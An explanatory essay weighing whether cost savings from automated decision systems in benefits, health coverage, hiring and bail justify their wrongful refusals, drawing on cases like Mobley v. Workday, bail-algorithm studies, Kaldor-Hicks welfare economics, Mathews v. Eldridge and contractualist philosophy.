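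So far the pilot affects few people. KFF expected only a modest effect in the first year because few patients use these treatments (*Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model*). In a June 2026 letter published by the Office of Representative DelBene (2026), members of Congress asked CMS how often doctors appeal and how often they win. Those figures would show whether the safeguards make wrongful refusals expensive for contractors, but an audit of unchallenged refusals would show much more.

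### Mobley v. Workday

An employer has even less reason than an insurer to find out which applicants it wrongly rejected. If it hires a good candidate, it may never notice that the software ranked a better one too low. Rejected applicants usually don't get an explanation or a chance to appeal.

Workday sells software that employers use to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, who sued the company in 2023, alleges that its AI recommendations discriminated against applicants because of their race, age or disability. He received one rejection at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Four other applicants over 40 joined the case. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and were turned down almost every time without an interview, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

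In May 2025 the judge let the age claims proceed on behalf of other applicants aged 40 and over, who had until March 2026 to join. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), a law firm, explains that the legal standard is lenient at this stage and that the company can ask the court to reverse the decision once both sides have exchanged evidence. The judge had already dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining question is mostly whether the software disadvantaged some groups, regardless of intent, according to Dorrian in *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*.

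Workday said 1.1 billion applications were rejected through its system in the period, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. This figure counts applications, so somebody who applied for 200 jobs could appear 200 times. It also includes rejections by human recruiters. If 100 people apply for one job, 99 will be rejected even if the employer chooses perfectly. Nobody has published an error rate for Workday's recommendations.

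To estimate how often hiring software wrongly rejects people, researchers would need to know how rejected applicants would have done in the job. They can test for discrimination more easily, by changing a single detail of an application and seeing whether the result changes. But a system could pass that test and still reject good candidates of every age and race. Someone it keeps rejecting may spend months on applications that never had a chance, and if many employers use the same software, applying elsewhere may not help.

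### Errors by language models

None of these cases shows how often current language models wrongly refuse people. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested three models built on language models by changing the names on CVs. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of the tests. This is good evidence that they treated equally qualified applicants differently, but the models are now old, and the study didn't test a real employer's hiring process.

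Language models can also make mistakes that Robodebt couldn't, such as leaving a failed treatment out of the summary of a medical file or describing an examination that never took place. A reviewer who reads only the summary would refuse the request for a reason that sounds sensible. To spot the mistake, the reviewer would have to read the file, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary.

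WISeR could provide better evidence if its contractors use language models and CMS publishes how they perform. EFF has asked CMS for any tests that check the contractors' software for accuracy, bias and made-up information. EFF says little is known about the AI systems, even after CMS released about 1,000 pages of records.

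## Can errors in automated decisions be justified by the total gains?

Large gains can justify some errors, but organisations rarely have the evidence to show that theirs do. They usually know how much automation saves them, but seldom how much a wrongful refusal harms the person refused. Research better supports the argument that well-designed software can make fewer mistakes than people, in which case there are no extra errors to justify.

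### The argument in four premises

Defenders seldom set out their reasoning in full. In its strongest form, it runs like this:

1. Every way of deciding makes errors.
2. Automation saves resources or makes better decisions overall.
3. These gains exceed the harm from any errors it adds.
4. A change whose gains exceed its harms is acceptable.

If all four are true, an automated system can be acceptable even though it wrongly refuses some people. Most people already think this way about roads. Thousands die on them, but closing them would do more harm.

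The fourth premise turns the Kaldor-Hicks test into a moral principle, so someone could accept every figure in the calculation and still find it unfair that a few people bear the harm. The other premises are mostly factual claims that evidence can support or undermine.

### 100,000 requests

Suppose a public body decides 100,000 benefit claims a year. Its staff cost $50 a case and wrongly refuse 3% of all claims. AI would cost $2 a case and wrongly refuse 5%. Assume neither approves anyone who doesn't qualify.

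AI saves $4.8 million and adds 2,000 wrongful refusals, so

break-even harm = $4.8 million / 2,000 = $2,400 per added refusal

If a wrongful refusal costs the person $1,000 on average, the added harm is $2 million and the net gain is $2.8 million. If it costs $3,000, the added harm is $6 million and the net loss is $1.2 million.

These amounts cover the harm people suffer beyond missing the payment, such as overdraft fees, an eviction or days spent on an appeal. The payment itself is a transfer. If each request is for $1,500, the extra refusals let the body keep another $3 million, and its accounts may show a saving of $7.8 million. But that $3 million belonged to the applicants, so society has saved only $4.8 million. Refusing a medical treatment is a little different because it frees up a doctor's time, and the patient's worse health then counts as a loss against that gain.

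A typical case can be a poor guide to the average. Imagine that 1,900 of the 2,000 people lose $500 each, while the other 100 lose their homes, at a cost of $50,000 each. Most of the 2,000 lose far less than $2,400, but the total harm is $5.95 million, so the switch to AI makes society worse off.

If AI wrongly refused only 2% of requests, it would save $4.8 million and make 1,000 fewer mistakes, so there would be no trade-off to defend. Whether the total gains can justify the errors therefore depends heavily on whether software decides better than people do.

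### People make mistakes too

Staff can do much worse than in the example, where about one in six of their refusals is wrong. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) reports that 45% of refusals in the main US food-aid programme in 2023 were wrong or broke the required procedure, up from 34% in 2019. State employees handle most of this work. The 45% includes people who didn't qualify but got a faulty notice, so fewer than 45% of the refusals kept food aid from someone entitled to it.

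Staff can also be slow. For much of 2020, over a third of Americans who applied for unemployment benefits waited more than a month for them. Agencies couldn't quickly fix the delays by hiring, since new staff typically train for six to eight weeks and many take far longer to learn the job. A correct decision that arrives after the rent is due can do as much harm as a wrong one. Software that clears a backlog may therefore prevent harm that error rates don't measure.

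The fact that every way of deciding makes errors doesn't excuse any particular error. Robodebt's debts had no legal basis, and mistakes by clerks don't justify them. The method with the fewest errors isn't necessarily the best, either. The law professor Kaplow (2015), in *Information and the Aim of Adjudication*, points out that the surest way to minimise errors in deciding cases is to stop deciding them. A benefits agency could avoid wrongly refusing anyone by approving everybody. Whether it should depends on how much the screening costs and what it prevents.

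Another objection is that people and software make different kinds of mistakes. The economist Sendhil Mullainathan notes that the same judge can treat similar cases differently from one day to the next. That is unfair, but it gives people a second chance. If the staff in the example made mistakes purely at random, and everyone they wrongly refused applied again, they would wrongly refuse only about 100 of those 3,000 a second time. AI that always gives the same answer to the same form would refuse all 5,000 again.

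Defenders can reply that a consistent mistake is easier to fix, because one change to the software can correct thousands of cases. But someone has to look for the mistake first, and Robodebt ran for more than four years.

### Judges against algorithms

Researchers have compared people and algorithms most thoroughly on bail decisions. American judges decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail, mainly by predicting whether the defendants would miss court or commit a crime if released.

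The founding study, *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018), compared judges in New York City with a machine-learning model trained to predict how defendants would behave if released. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows what the defendants in jail would have done if a judge had released them.

The researchers dealt with this partly by using the nearly random assignment of cases to judges, which gives lenient and strict judges similar defendants. Say a lenient judge releases 90 out of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80. The model can pick the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and the researchers can treat those ten as if they had been jailed. The other 80 were in fact released, so the researchers know how they behaved and can compare them with the strict judge's 80.

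In one simulation, following the model cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number of people in jail by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Judges were making mistakes in both directions. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2024) reports that they jailed about 10% of defendants who posed almost no risk, and released nearly half of some groups whose predicted risk was as high as four in five.

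A judge can see things that the model can't, such as whether a defendant seems remorseful. But a judge can also be tired, or read too much into someone's manner. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, describe the difference roughly like this:

algorithm's prediction = *f*(recorded facts)

judge's prediction = *g*(recorded facts, unrecorded facts, noise)

The judge can do better than an algorithm if the unrecorded facts help more than the noise hurts. But judges may not use many of those facts. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees with only a few cues can accurately reproduce judges' bail decisions. It still gives reasons to let a judge overrule an algorithm, such as a mistake in the data or an unusual case.

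Dressel and Farid found that people with little or no expertise predicted reoffending as well as COMPAS, a commercial risk tool. Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* and got nearly the same result, but algorithms did better than people on three other datasets. Their advantage was especially large when people didn't find out straight away whether each prediction was right, which is closer to a judge's situation.

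Dyevre and Shahvaroughi reviewed the wider research and concluded that the results are mixed. They also describe how well existing risk tools perform, using a measure called AUC. If a defendant who went on to reoffend or miss court is paired at random with one who didn't, AUC is the chance that the tool gives the first a higher risk score. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect tool 1. A review of six tools for bail decisions found AUCs between 0.64 and 0.73, which means the tools rank roughly three pairs in ten the wrong way round.

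Most of these tools use older statistical formulas rather than the kind of machine learning that Kleinberg and colleagues tested. Their mediocre scores don't refute the New York simulation, but a court that bought one of these formulas can't cite the simulation as evidence that the formula works well. Results from either kind of tool don't show how accurately today's language models would decide a benefit claim.

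### Benefits per public dollar

Ludwig and colleagues make the most ambitious case for algorithms. They calculate what society gets for each dollar the government spends:

benefit per public dollar = gain to the people affected / (upfront cost − savings to the government)

The researchers call a result infinite when people gain and the government saves more than it spends. All four uses they examined had this result.

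| Use | Estimated change | Gain to the people affected | Effect on public money | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bail in New York City | 1,000 fewer people jailed a year | $3.2 million | Saves $34.5 million, costs about $4 million | Simulation and early figures from use |
| Workplace safety inspections | About 15,900 fewer serious injuries | $844 million | $209 million more in tax | Simulation |
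| Tests for heart attacks | 35% fewer tests | Less time and pain | Saves $4.8 billion a year | Simulation |
| College course placement | Fewer remedial classes | $150 per student | Saves $230 and costs $140 per student | Randomised trial |

The New York result would hold even if the tool prevented far fewer jailings than the researchers expect. They estimate that each jailing it prevents saves the city $34,500, so it would cover a yearly cost of $4 million by preventing about 116 jailings, compared with the 1,000 they expect.

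But a policy counts as "infinite" even if it leaves people only slightly better off and saves the government a single dollar. About 15% of the 130 traditional policies in the database the researchers used also qualify. The $209 million in the table is tax on the $844 million, so it isn't an additional gain to society. Only the college study measured the results in a randomised trial. The formal evaluation of the New York tool was still under way when the researchers wrote the paper, and Ludwig runs the research centre that helped build the tool.

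Ludwig and colleagues looked for carefully designed algorithms. They say it would be premature to claim that algorithms beat other policies on average, and they call for more research. Their results show what good software might achieve, so an agency that buys a cheap product and never tests it can't assume it will do as well.

In all four uses, the software is supposed to improve on the existing method without making the overall results worse, as in the version of the 100,000 requests where AI wrongly refuses 2%. These uses support the claim that automation can decide better, but they don't show that lower costs justify more errors.

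### Why a good test score may not mean good decisions

In 2017 the health technology company Epic released a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic said the tool's AUC was between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it over the next five years. A 2021 study measured an AUC of 0.63. Epic later stopped selling the one-size-fits-all version.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, use this case to argue that such failures are inherent in systems that use machine learning to predict someone's future and then make decisions about that person based on the prediction. This category includes bail scores and credit models but not fixed rules like Robodebt's.

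Several of the seven flaws they identify can make a system look more accurate than it is. Courts don't have records of every crime, so developers predict arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. A lender's model learns only from people who got a loan, but it has to judge everyone who applies. A model can also fail in a new place. In some areas that used one bail tool, violent reoffending was less than a tenth as common as in the data used to build it, so the tool exaggerated the danger and too many people went to jail.

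Even an accurate prediction can lead to a bad decision. One model predicted that hospital patients with asthma were less likely to need readmission. They did well because doctors often sent them to intensive care. A hospital that gave them less care because of their low scores would have removed the treatment that protected them.

In the 100,000-request example, the answer can easily change if the AI makes more errors in use than in testing. If it wrongly refuses 5% in the supplier's tests but 7% in practice, it adds 4,000 wrongful refusals instead of 2,000. The saving stays the same, so the break-even harm per added refusal falls from $2,400 to $1,200.

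Wang and colleagues checked eight consequential systems and found at least partial evidence of every flaw in all eight. "Partial" includes evidence from similar systems and the researchers' own analysis, so the finding is weaker than it sounds. They also chose the systems for their importance, so these may not be typical. The result suggests that the flaws are common but does not show how much harm they do.

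Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody should use such a system unless its developer can show how it avoids the flaws. This seems right for a new system with serious consequences, but it would be a mistake to apply the standard only to software. If staff get a large share of refusals wrong, keeping them in charge needs a justification too. They partly accept this, saying that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative is worse. Ho and colleagues propose a more even-handed rule that agencies should measure how often both their staff and their software get things wrong.

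### When a person still makes the final decision

Courts mostly use risk tools to advise judges, who can ignore them, so the gains predicted by simulations may never occur. Ludwig and colleagues cite research on a tool in Virginia that produced no detectable change in crime or jailing. Judges in Kentucky followed their tool at first, then drifted back towards their old habits. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that, across the research on bail and sentencing, tools had changed decisions modestly at most.

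A score can also change what people pay attention to. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes laboratory experiments by Green and Chen in which risk scores changed how much weight people gave to risk compared with other considerations. A judge who sees a score might predict reoffending more accurately but still make a worse decision, because they think less about what jail would do to the defendant's children.

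Keeping a person in charge also costs money. If the staff in the example read the AI's advice and then spend as long as before on every case, each decision costs $52 instead of $50. The AI would then be worth buying only if it reduced errors. A supplier can't fairly promise both the savings of a system that works alone and the safety of one in which a person considers every case.

### When more places help more than better predictions

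Sometimes an agency refuses qualified people because it has run out of money. A more accurate system can then change who goes without help, but not how many people do.

Suppose a training scheme has 100 places and 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 would find a job because of the training. Staff currently give 60 of the places to people in that group. Perfect predictions would raise this to 100, so 40 more people would find work. Alternatively, the scheme could add 100 places. If staff chose equally well for the new places, 60 more people would find work.

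The better choice depends on the price. If a place costs $2,000, adding places costs about $3,333 for each extra person who finds work. To beat that, even software with perfect predictions would have to cost less than about $133,000. If staff had picked only 30 of the right people to begin with, perfect predictions would help 70 more people, while the extra places would help only 30. Better predictions therefore help most when an agency currently chooses badly.

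*The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2023) works out when better predictions add more welfare than helping more people, using several common statistical models. Its results are mainly theoretical, but they show a gap in many business cases for AI, which compare new software only with old software and not with helping more people.

Defenders have a good answer if automation frees up the money. The $4.8 million from the benefits example would pay for 2,400 training places. But the agency has to be allowed to keep the money and spend it on training, and it has to actually do so. If the government uses it for a tax cut, the people the agency refuses get no more help than before.

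### Checking the refusals

The third premise compares AI with the staff it replaces, which leaves out the option of using AI for the easy work and people for the work where mistakes do the most harm.

Suppose 15,000 of the 100,000 requests come from people who don't qualify. The AI refuses all of those plus 5,000 valid ones, or 20,000 in all. If staff recheck every refusal at $50 each, the rechecks cost $1 million. Suppose they catch 3,000 of the 5,000 mistakes and never overturn a correct refusal.

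| | Cost of deciding | Wrongful refusals | Total cost if each does $1,000 of harm | Total cost if each does $3,000 of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | $5.0 million | 3,000 | $8.0 million | $14.0 million |
| AI alone | $0.2 million | 5,000 | $5.2 million | $15.2 million |
| AI, with staff checking refusals | $1.2 million | 2,000 | $3.2 million | $7.2 million |

AI with checks is the best of the three options at either level of harm. It costs much less than relying on staff and makes fewer mistakes. Correcting each mistake costs about $333, so the checks are worthwhile whenever a wrongful refusal does more harm than that. If a wrongful refusal does $1,000 of harm, AI alone is better than the body's old system, but the body still couldn't justify the 3,000 mistakes that it could have corrected for a third of the harm they do.

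Wang and colleagues argue that proper explanations and appeals would remove the efficiency that makes automation attractive. In this example, the checks cost only about a fifth of the saving, but that share depends on how many people the system rejects. If an employer used the same AI to reject 95,000 of 100,000 job applicants, checking every rejection would cost $4.75 million, almost the whole saving. The employer might only be able to afford to check a sample.

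The result also depends on whether checkers examine each refusal carefully. If they approve the software's refusals in batches, as patients allege that Cigna's doctors did, they might catch 300 mistakes instead of 3,000. Each correction would then cost $3,333, and the checks would mainly make the system look safer.

### What accuracy is worth

Economists who study the law have long treated accuracy as something that can cost more than it is worth. Kaplow compares it to a medical test, which isn't worth much if it couldn't change the patient's treatment, however precise it is. How much to spend on accuracy depends on what happens when decisions are wrong.

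This also means that the most accurate system isn't always the best. An agency that wants to do the least harm should approve a request if

*p* × harm from a wrongful refusal > (1 − *p*) × harm from a wrongful approval

where *p* is the chance that the person qualifies. Suppose that chance is only 30%, but a wrongful refusal would do $10,000 of harm and a wrongful approval only $1,000. Refusing does $3,000 of harm on average, while approving does $700. The agency should approve the request, even though the person probably doesn't qualify. Software designed to get as many decisions right as possible would refuse it.

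Kaplow applies this reasoning to decisions about licences and new drugs, among others, and concludes that many trivial mistakes can be better than a few disastrous ones. This supports the case for automation when the stakes are low. Few people would object if a library used cheap software to decide who can borrow an extra book, even if it was wrong fairly often. When someone may lose a home or go without treatment, the same reasoning favours approving doubtful cases and paying for more checks.

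People also change their behaviour based on the decisions they expect. If a benefits system becomes known for refusing valid claims, some people who qualify will stop applying. They won't appear in its error rate, which might even fall. So the 2,000 added refusals in the example could understate the harm from AI. To measure that harm, an agency would also have to look at how many eligible people apply.

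### How American courts weigh errors against costs

American law has openly accepted some trade-offs of this kind since the Supreme Court decided *Mathews v. Eldridge* in 1976. The government had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing medical reports and a questionnaire. He argued that the Constitution's guarantee of due process entitled him to a hearing before his benefits were stopped.

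The Court said judges should weigh three things when someone asks for a safeguard like this. They are what the person stands to lose, how likely the existing procedure is to get it wrong and how much the safeguard would help, and the government's interest, including what the safeguard would cost. The Court didn't turn this into a formula, but the economic version would be to add a safeguard if

fall in the risk of error × loss from an error > cost of the safeguard

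By that standard, it is worth spending $50 to check each refusal in the example if a mistake does more than about $333 of harm, because checking corrects a mistake in 15% of refusals.

The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that he could get a full hearing later, with back pay if he won, and that medical reports were usually reliable. It also said that money for extra hearings may come "out of the pockets of the deserving", because welfare budgets are limited. In *Goldberg v. Kelly*, it had earlier ruled that people on welfare must get a hearing before losing their payments, since they may have nothing else to live on. Disability benefits didn't depend on being poor, so the Court expected a mistake to do less harm.

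The Court also faced the problem of using appeals to measure errors. Between 3.3% and 58.6% of decisions had been reversed, depending on how the two sides counted, and the Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive.

Defenders of automation can fairly cite *Mathews* to show that the law doesn't demand perfection from the government, but the ruling let the government delay a hearing, not skip it. The constitutional rule also applies only to the state, so it gives no similar right to a hearing to someone rejected by a private employer's software.

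The test may be harder for AI to pass than defenders expect. Ho and colleagues argue that adopting AI without evaluating it probably violates due process, because an agency can't weigh a risk of error it has never measured. Garrett (2025) reports in *Artificial Intelligence and Procedural Due Process* that judges have begun to enforce due process rights against government use of automated decisions.

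The *Mathews* majority said that the rules should reflect the risk of error in the "generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". It assumed that a disabled worker who lost benefits would usually have other support. Justice Brennan wrote in dissent that a lender had foreclosed on the Eldridges' home, they had lost their furniture, and the whole family was sleeping in one bed.

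## Is it fair that a few people bear the cost of the errors?

It can be fair if everyone faced a similar risk beforehand and the organisation compensates the people it wrongs. Automated decisions often meet neither condition, because mistakes tend to fall on particular kinds of people, many of whom never get their money back. Philosophers disagree about whether a large enough total gain can make up for that.

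The public body that decides 100,000 benefit claims a year saves $4.8 million by switching to AI, but the AI wrongly refuses 2,000 more people than the staff did. Suppose the body shares the saving equally among all the applicants, so each gets $48, and each of the 2,000 people wrongly refused loses $2,000. The gains total $4.8 million and the losses $4 million, for a net gain of $800,000.

### Compensation that nobody has to pay

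The switch passes the Kaldor-Hicks test, because the winners could cover the losses and still have $800,000 left. Nicholas Kaldor proposed the test in 1939, with Britain's 1846 repeal of the Corn Laws as his example. The repeal made bread cheaper but cost landowners money. Kaldor argued that an economist could recommend it by showing that, even after full compensation for the losers, "the rest of the community will still be better off than before", according to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law's *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*. He considered it a political question whether the landowners should actually get any money.

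The test let economists avoid comparing one person's satisfaction with another's. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, likened such comparisons to taking a temperature with many thermometers that all work differently. But he was uneasy about leaving losers uncompensated, and complained that past reforms had produced "a roll of victims, sufficient to give all sound policy a bad name."

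Hicks wanted economists to consider each reform together with a way of compensating the people who lose from it, and to count any economic damage from the payments. He didn't think losers should always be compensated. He expected many reforms with small gains to fail this test. By that standard, the public body should switch only if the extra cost of finding and paying the 2,000 people is less than $800,000.

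Vilfredo Pareto is sometimes credited with an early version of the test, but in 1894 he took a stricter view. He held that compensation should count only if someone actually pays it, as Kemp and Pezanis-Christou (1999) show in *Pareto's compensation principle*. Actual payment matters because a woman whom the AI wrongly refuses can't pay her rent with money that the other applicants could have given her but didn't.

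The test also counts a dollar the same whoever gains or loses it. In the example, the gains are 1.2 times the losses, so the switch does more harm than good if a dollar matters over 20% more to the people losing $2,000 than to the people gaining $48. That seems likely, because losing $2,000 at once can mean missing the rent, while many people would barely notice an extra $48. The difference would be bigger if the government used the saving to cut taxes, since taxpayers are richer on average than people who claim benefits. Ng argues in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* that economists can't answer questions about distribution without making the comparisons that the test avoids.

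The economist Tibor Scitovsky also found a logical flaw in the test. When a change produces more of one good and less of another, the test can approve the change and then approve reversing it. This isn't a problem in the example, where all gains and losses are in dollars and prices stay the same.

### Can many small gains outweigh a large loss?

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up everyone's gains and losses treats society as if it were one person. Someone may sensibly accept a painful operation for better health later, because the same person gets the benefit. But the 2,000 people who lose $2,000 get nothing from the $48 that goes to somebody else. According to *So severe and close restraint*, critics make the same objection to cost-benefit analysis. They say a policy should be justifiable to everyone it affects, including those who lose.

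T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) has the best-known example. Jones is trapped under equipment in the transmitter room of a television station, getting very painful electric shocks. Rescuers can either interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes to free him now, or leave him there for an hour until the match ends. Scanlon thinks they should free him at once, however many people are watching. He compares complaints one person at a time, and no single viewer has a complaint as strong as Jones's.

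If we compare people one at a time, the public body shouldn't switch to AI, because losing $2,000 is worse than missing out on $48. The number of people who gain makes no difference. Ignoring that number seems right in Jones's case, but it can't be right in general. If one person stood to lose $2,000 and a million stood to gain $1,900 each, this method would still rule out the change.

In *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (2014), Alex Voorhoeve suggests a compromise in which we may add up smaller claims only if each is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The test is whether someone could reasonably put their own smaller interest ahead of a stranger's larger one. Someone might reasonably refuse to lose a hand to save a stranger's life, so saving enough hands could outweigh saving a life. But no number of headaches could outweigh a life, because nobody could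 reasonably let a stranger die to avoid a headache.

If a wrongful refusal leads to an eviction, the $48 gains probably don't count on this view. But if the public body spent its $4.8 million on preventing 2,400 other evictions, at $2,000 each, the gains would be as serious as the losses, and we could add them up. How an organisation uses its savings can therefore matter a lot, even if the total stays the same. It is hard to decide where the cut-off lies, because Voorhoeve's question is easy to answer for headaches but not for, say, $300 against $2,000.

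### Roads, medicine and prior risk

Consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, reply that people already accept such trades on the roads and in medicine, where doctors give vaccines that very rarely cause a serious reaction. Fried's *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* (2012) argues that many proposed alternatives to adding up gains and losses still do so under another name, and that the rest would forbid all action if applied to ordinary conduct that puts others at some risk.

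This is a serious problem for Scanlon's method, at least if we compare what actually happens to people. But roads and vaccines have something in common that the transmitter room lacks. Most people who run the risk also get the benefit, and nobody knows beforehand who will be unlucky. We could therefore compare people's prospects instead. If every applicant in the example has the same 2% chance of being one of the 2,000, then

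expected gain per applicant = $48 − 2% × $2,000 = $8

so on average each of them has something to gain from the switch.

*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick, 2015) defends this kind of reasoning with an example about a virus that will otherwise kill a million children. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a permanent limp. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of escaping unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying, so about 1,000 would die. Frick argues that doctors may choose the second because it gives every child better prospects, but that if they knew which children would die, they couldn't justify the choice to those children.

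Frick also says that when a plan has several steps, each step must be justifiable to the people it affects when it is taken. Otherwise scientists could hold a lottery to choose someone for a deadly experiment, as long as everyone in the lottery stood to gain from the results. By the same reasoning, a shared risk might justify introducing the AI, but it can't justify continuing to refuse someone after discovering that the refusal was a mistake.

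The bigger difficulty is that errors seldom fall at random. Robodebt went wrong for people whose earnings varied from one fortnight to the next. Suppose 10,000 of the applicants have irregular incomes and all 2,000 added errors fall on them. Each then has a 20% chance of losing $2,000:

expected gain with an irregular income = $48 − 20% × $2,000 = −$352

The other 90,000 gain $48 with no added risk. The average gain across all applicants is still $8, but the people with irregular incomes have good reason to object before the system makes any decisions.

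The argument from prior risk also gives organisations a reason not to check which people their software makes errors about, because without checking they can go on saying that everyone faces the same 2% risk. Organisations should therefore have to show that the risk is roughly equal before they rely on the argument.

*Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope* (James, 2012) describes the general dilemma: if we judge a policy by what actually happens to each person, we can hardly justify any policy that creates risk, but if we judge it only by what people could expect, our reasoning is hard to distinguish from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"* (John, 2014) finds that judging policies by the risks people faced beforehand gives sensible answers in many public health cases, but may be impossible to reconcile with all of our moral intuitions.

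### Paying the people who lose

Fully compensating the 2,000 people would cost $4 million, leaving $800,000 of the saving, or $8 for each applicant. Everyone would then be certain to get the $8 that they would otherwise get only on average. This is an improvement, because someone with no savings might sensibly turn down an average gain of $8 that came with a 2% risk of losing $2,000.

A public body that refuses to compensate the people harmed by its AI's errors is in an awkward position, because it justified the AI by claiming that the gains exceed the harms. If that's true, the gains are large enough to compensate everyone harmed, leaving aside the cost of finding them. If the gains are too small to do that, they don't exceed the harms, and the case for switching to AI fails.

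Hicks considered the argument that people who lose out should have allowed for the risk. He thought it was probably decisive for ordinary changes such as new inventions, but warned against assuming it always is. The argument is stronger for a translator who loses work to AI than for someone wrongly denied benefits. The translator may have some chance to save money or learn another trade, while the applicant can't choose a different benefits agency or buy insurance against its mistakes.

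It isn't enough to say that everyone accepted a fair gamble, either. In *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, Endörfer argues that we can't explain why victims of useful but risky activities should be compensated if we look only at people's prospects beforehand. If those prospects already justified the gamble, the losers seem to have no complaint left. We would also need to care about what actually happened to them.

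A more practical objection is that the people wronged are hard to identify. In the example, the AI wrongly refuses 5,000 people, and the staff would have wrongly refused 3,000. Even an audit that found all 5,000 couldn't show which of them the staff would have approved. Paying all of them $2,000 would cost $10 million, more than twice the saving. Paying them $800 each would cost $4 million but leave each person $1,200 short.

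However, much of that $10 million is for harm that the old system was already causing and the body wasn't paying for. The AI increases the total, but the body can't fairly blame all of it on the idea of compensation. The body also has a list of everyone it refused, so it is much better placed than the applicants to look for mistakes. This was easy with Robodebt, because all the debts relied on the same unlawful calculation, so the government could refund people without asking each of them to prove anything. Scattered mistakes by a predictive model are harder to find, because someone has to re-examine individual cases.

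### Is a wrongful refusal more than a loss?

Money may not fully compensate someone whom an organisation has treated unjustly. In *A Matter of Principle* (1985), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished two harms from a wrongful conviction. An innocent prisoner suffers from losing their freedom, just as a guilty one does, and Dworkin called this bare harm. The innocent prisoner also suffers an injustice, which Dworkin called moral harm.

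Benefit decisions can do moral harm too. Suppose two people each lose $2,000 in benefits, one because parliament cut everyone's payments and the other because software wrongly decided that she had lied about her income. Only the second was legally entitled to the money, and she also has to live with a false accusation. In the example, the net gain is $400 for each added refusal. If we give the injustice of a refusal more weight than that, the switch does more harm than good.

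Dworkin thought some mistakes are acceptable. He denied that people have a right to the most accurate procedures possible, because a society that paid for them would have too little left for other things. But he thought people have a right to procedures that give moral harm its proper weight, and the same weight for everyone. A government would violate that right if it held careful hearings before accusing companies of tax fraud but used software to accuse benefit claimants without any check.

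The same reasoning can favour automation. If AI makes fewer wrongful refusals than the staff, keeping the staff does more moral harm.

It is less clear that a private employer or lender wrongs applicants by choosing badly, because they usually have no right to the job or the loan. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) imagine a manager who interviews only people with purple shoelaces. They argue that a single arbitrary decision like this doesn't wrong the rejected applicants unless it violates some other right, such as a right against racial discrimination.

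### Reasons and appeals

Creel and Hellman write that explanations can help stop employers and lenders from using forbidden reasons such as race, show applicants what to improve, and reveal mistakes in the data. If a lender tells a woman that it refused her because of a past bankruptcy, and she has never been bankrupt, she can ask it to correct the record. Even with a right to appeal, she wouldn't know what to correct without the explanation.

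Defenders of automation can reply that human decision-makers often don't give reasons or allow appeals either, and that a manager who gives a reason may not know what influenced the choice. This is a good objection to demanding explanations only from software, but it is also a reason to demand more of the people who make these decisions.

Software with fixed rules can show every applicant exactly which condition they failed. A language model can also write a reason for each refusal, but that reason may not match what produced the decision. An applicant who gets a convincing but inaccurate reason could waste an appeal on the wrong point.

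### When the same people lose every time

The argument from prior risk looks better over a lifetime if mistakes fall on different people each time. Suppose someone deals with 50 systems like the one in the example. She gains $2,400 before any mistakes and can expect about one mistake, which costs her $2,000. If the mistakes are independent, about 74% of people face no more than one and come out ahead. If the same 2% lose every time, the total gain is the same, but each of them ends up $97,600 worse off while everyone else gains $2,400.

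Creel and Hellman think arbitrary rejection becomes a moral problem when it keeps happening to the same people. Someone rejected by one eccentric manager can apply elsewhere, but that may not help if many employers use the same software, or different software built from the same data. They suggest adding some randomness to the decisions so that the same people aren't rejected everywhere.

Sharing software can also lower the total gain. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that two firms can hire worse people on average by sharing an algorithm than by each using its own, even if the shared one is more accurate. With separate algorithms, one firm may spot a good candidate the other missed.

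Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, tested whether systems that share components all fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably made this problem worse. Results were mixed for systems built on the same foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks.

### Evidence from hiring

The best evidence from real employers comes from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants using online games. Its models scored traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) covers about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Most employers had their own models, but an applicant's game results carried over to other applications for up to 330 days. On average, the models rejected 42% of applications.

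Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were rejected for all ten. If each application had independently had a 42% chance of rejection, only about 0.02% would have been rejected for all ten. The researchers' own comparison, which allows for some positions being harder to get than others, also showed more people being rejected everywhere than chance would explain.

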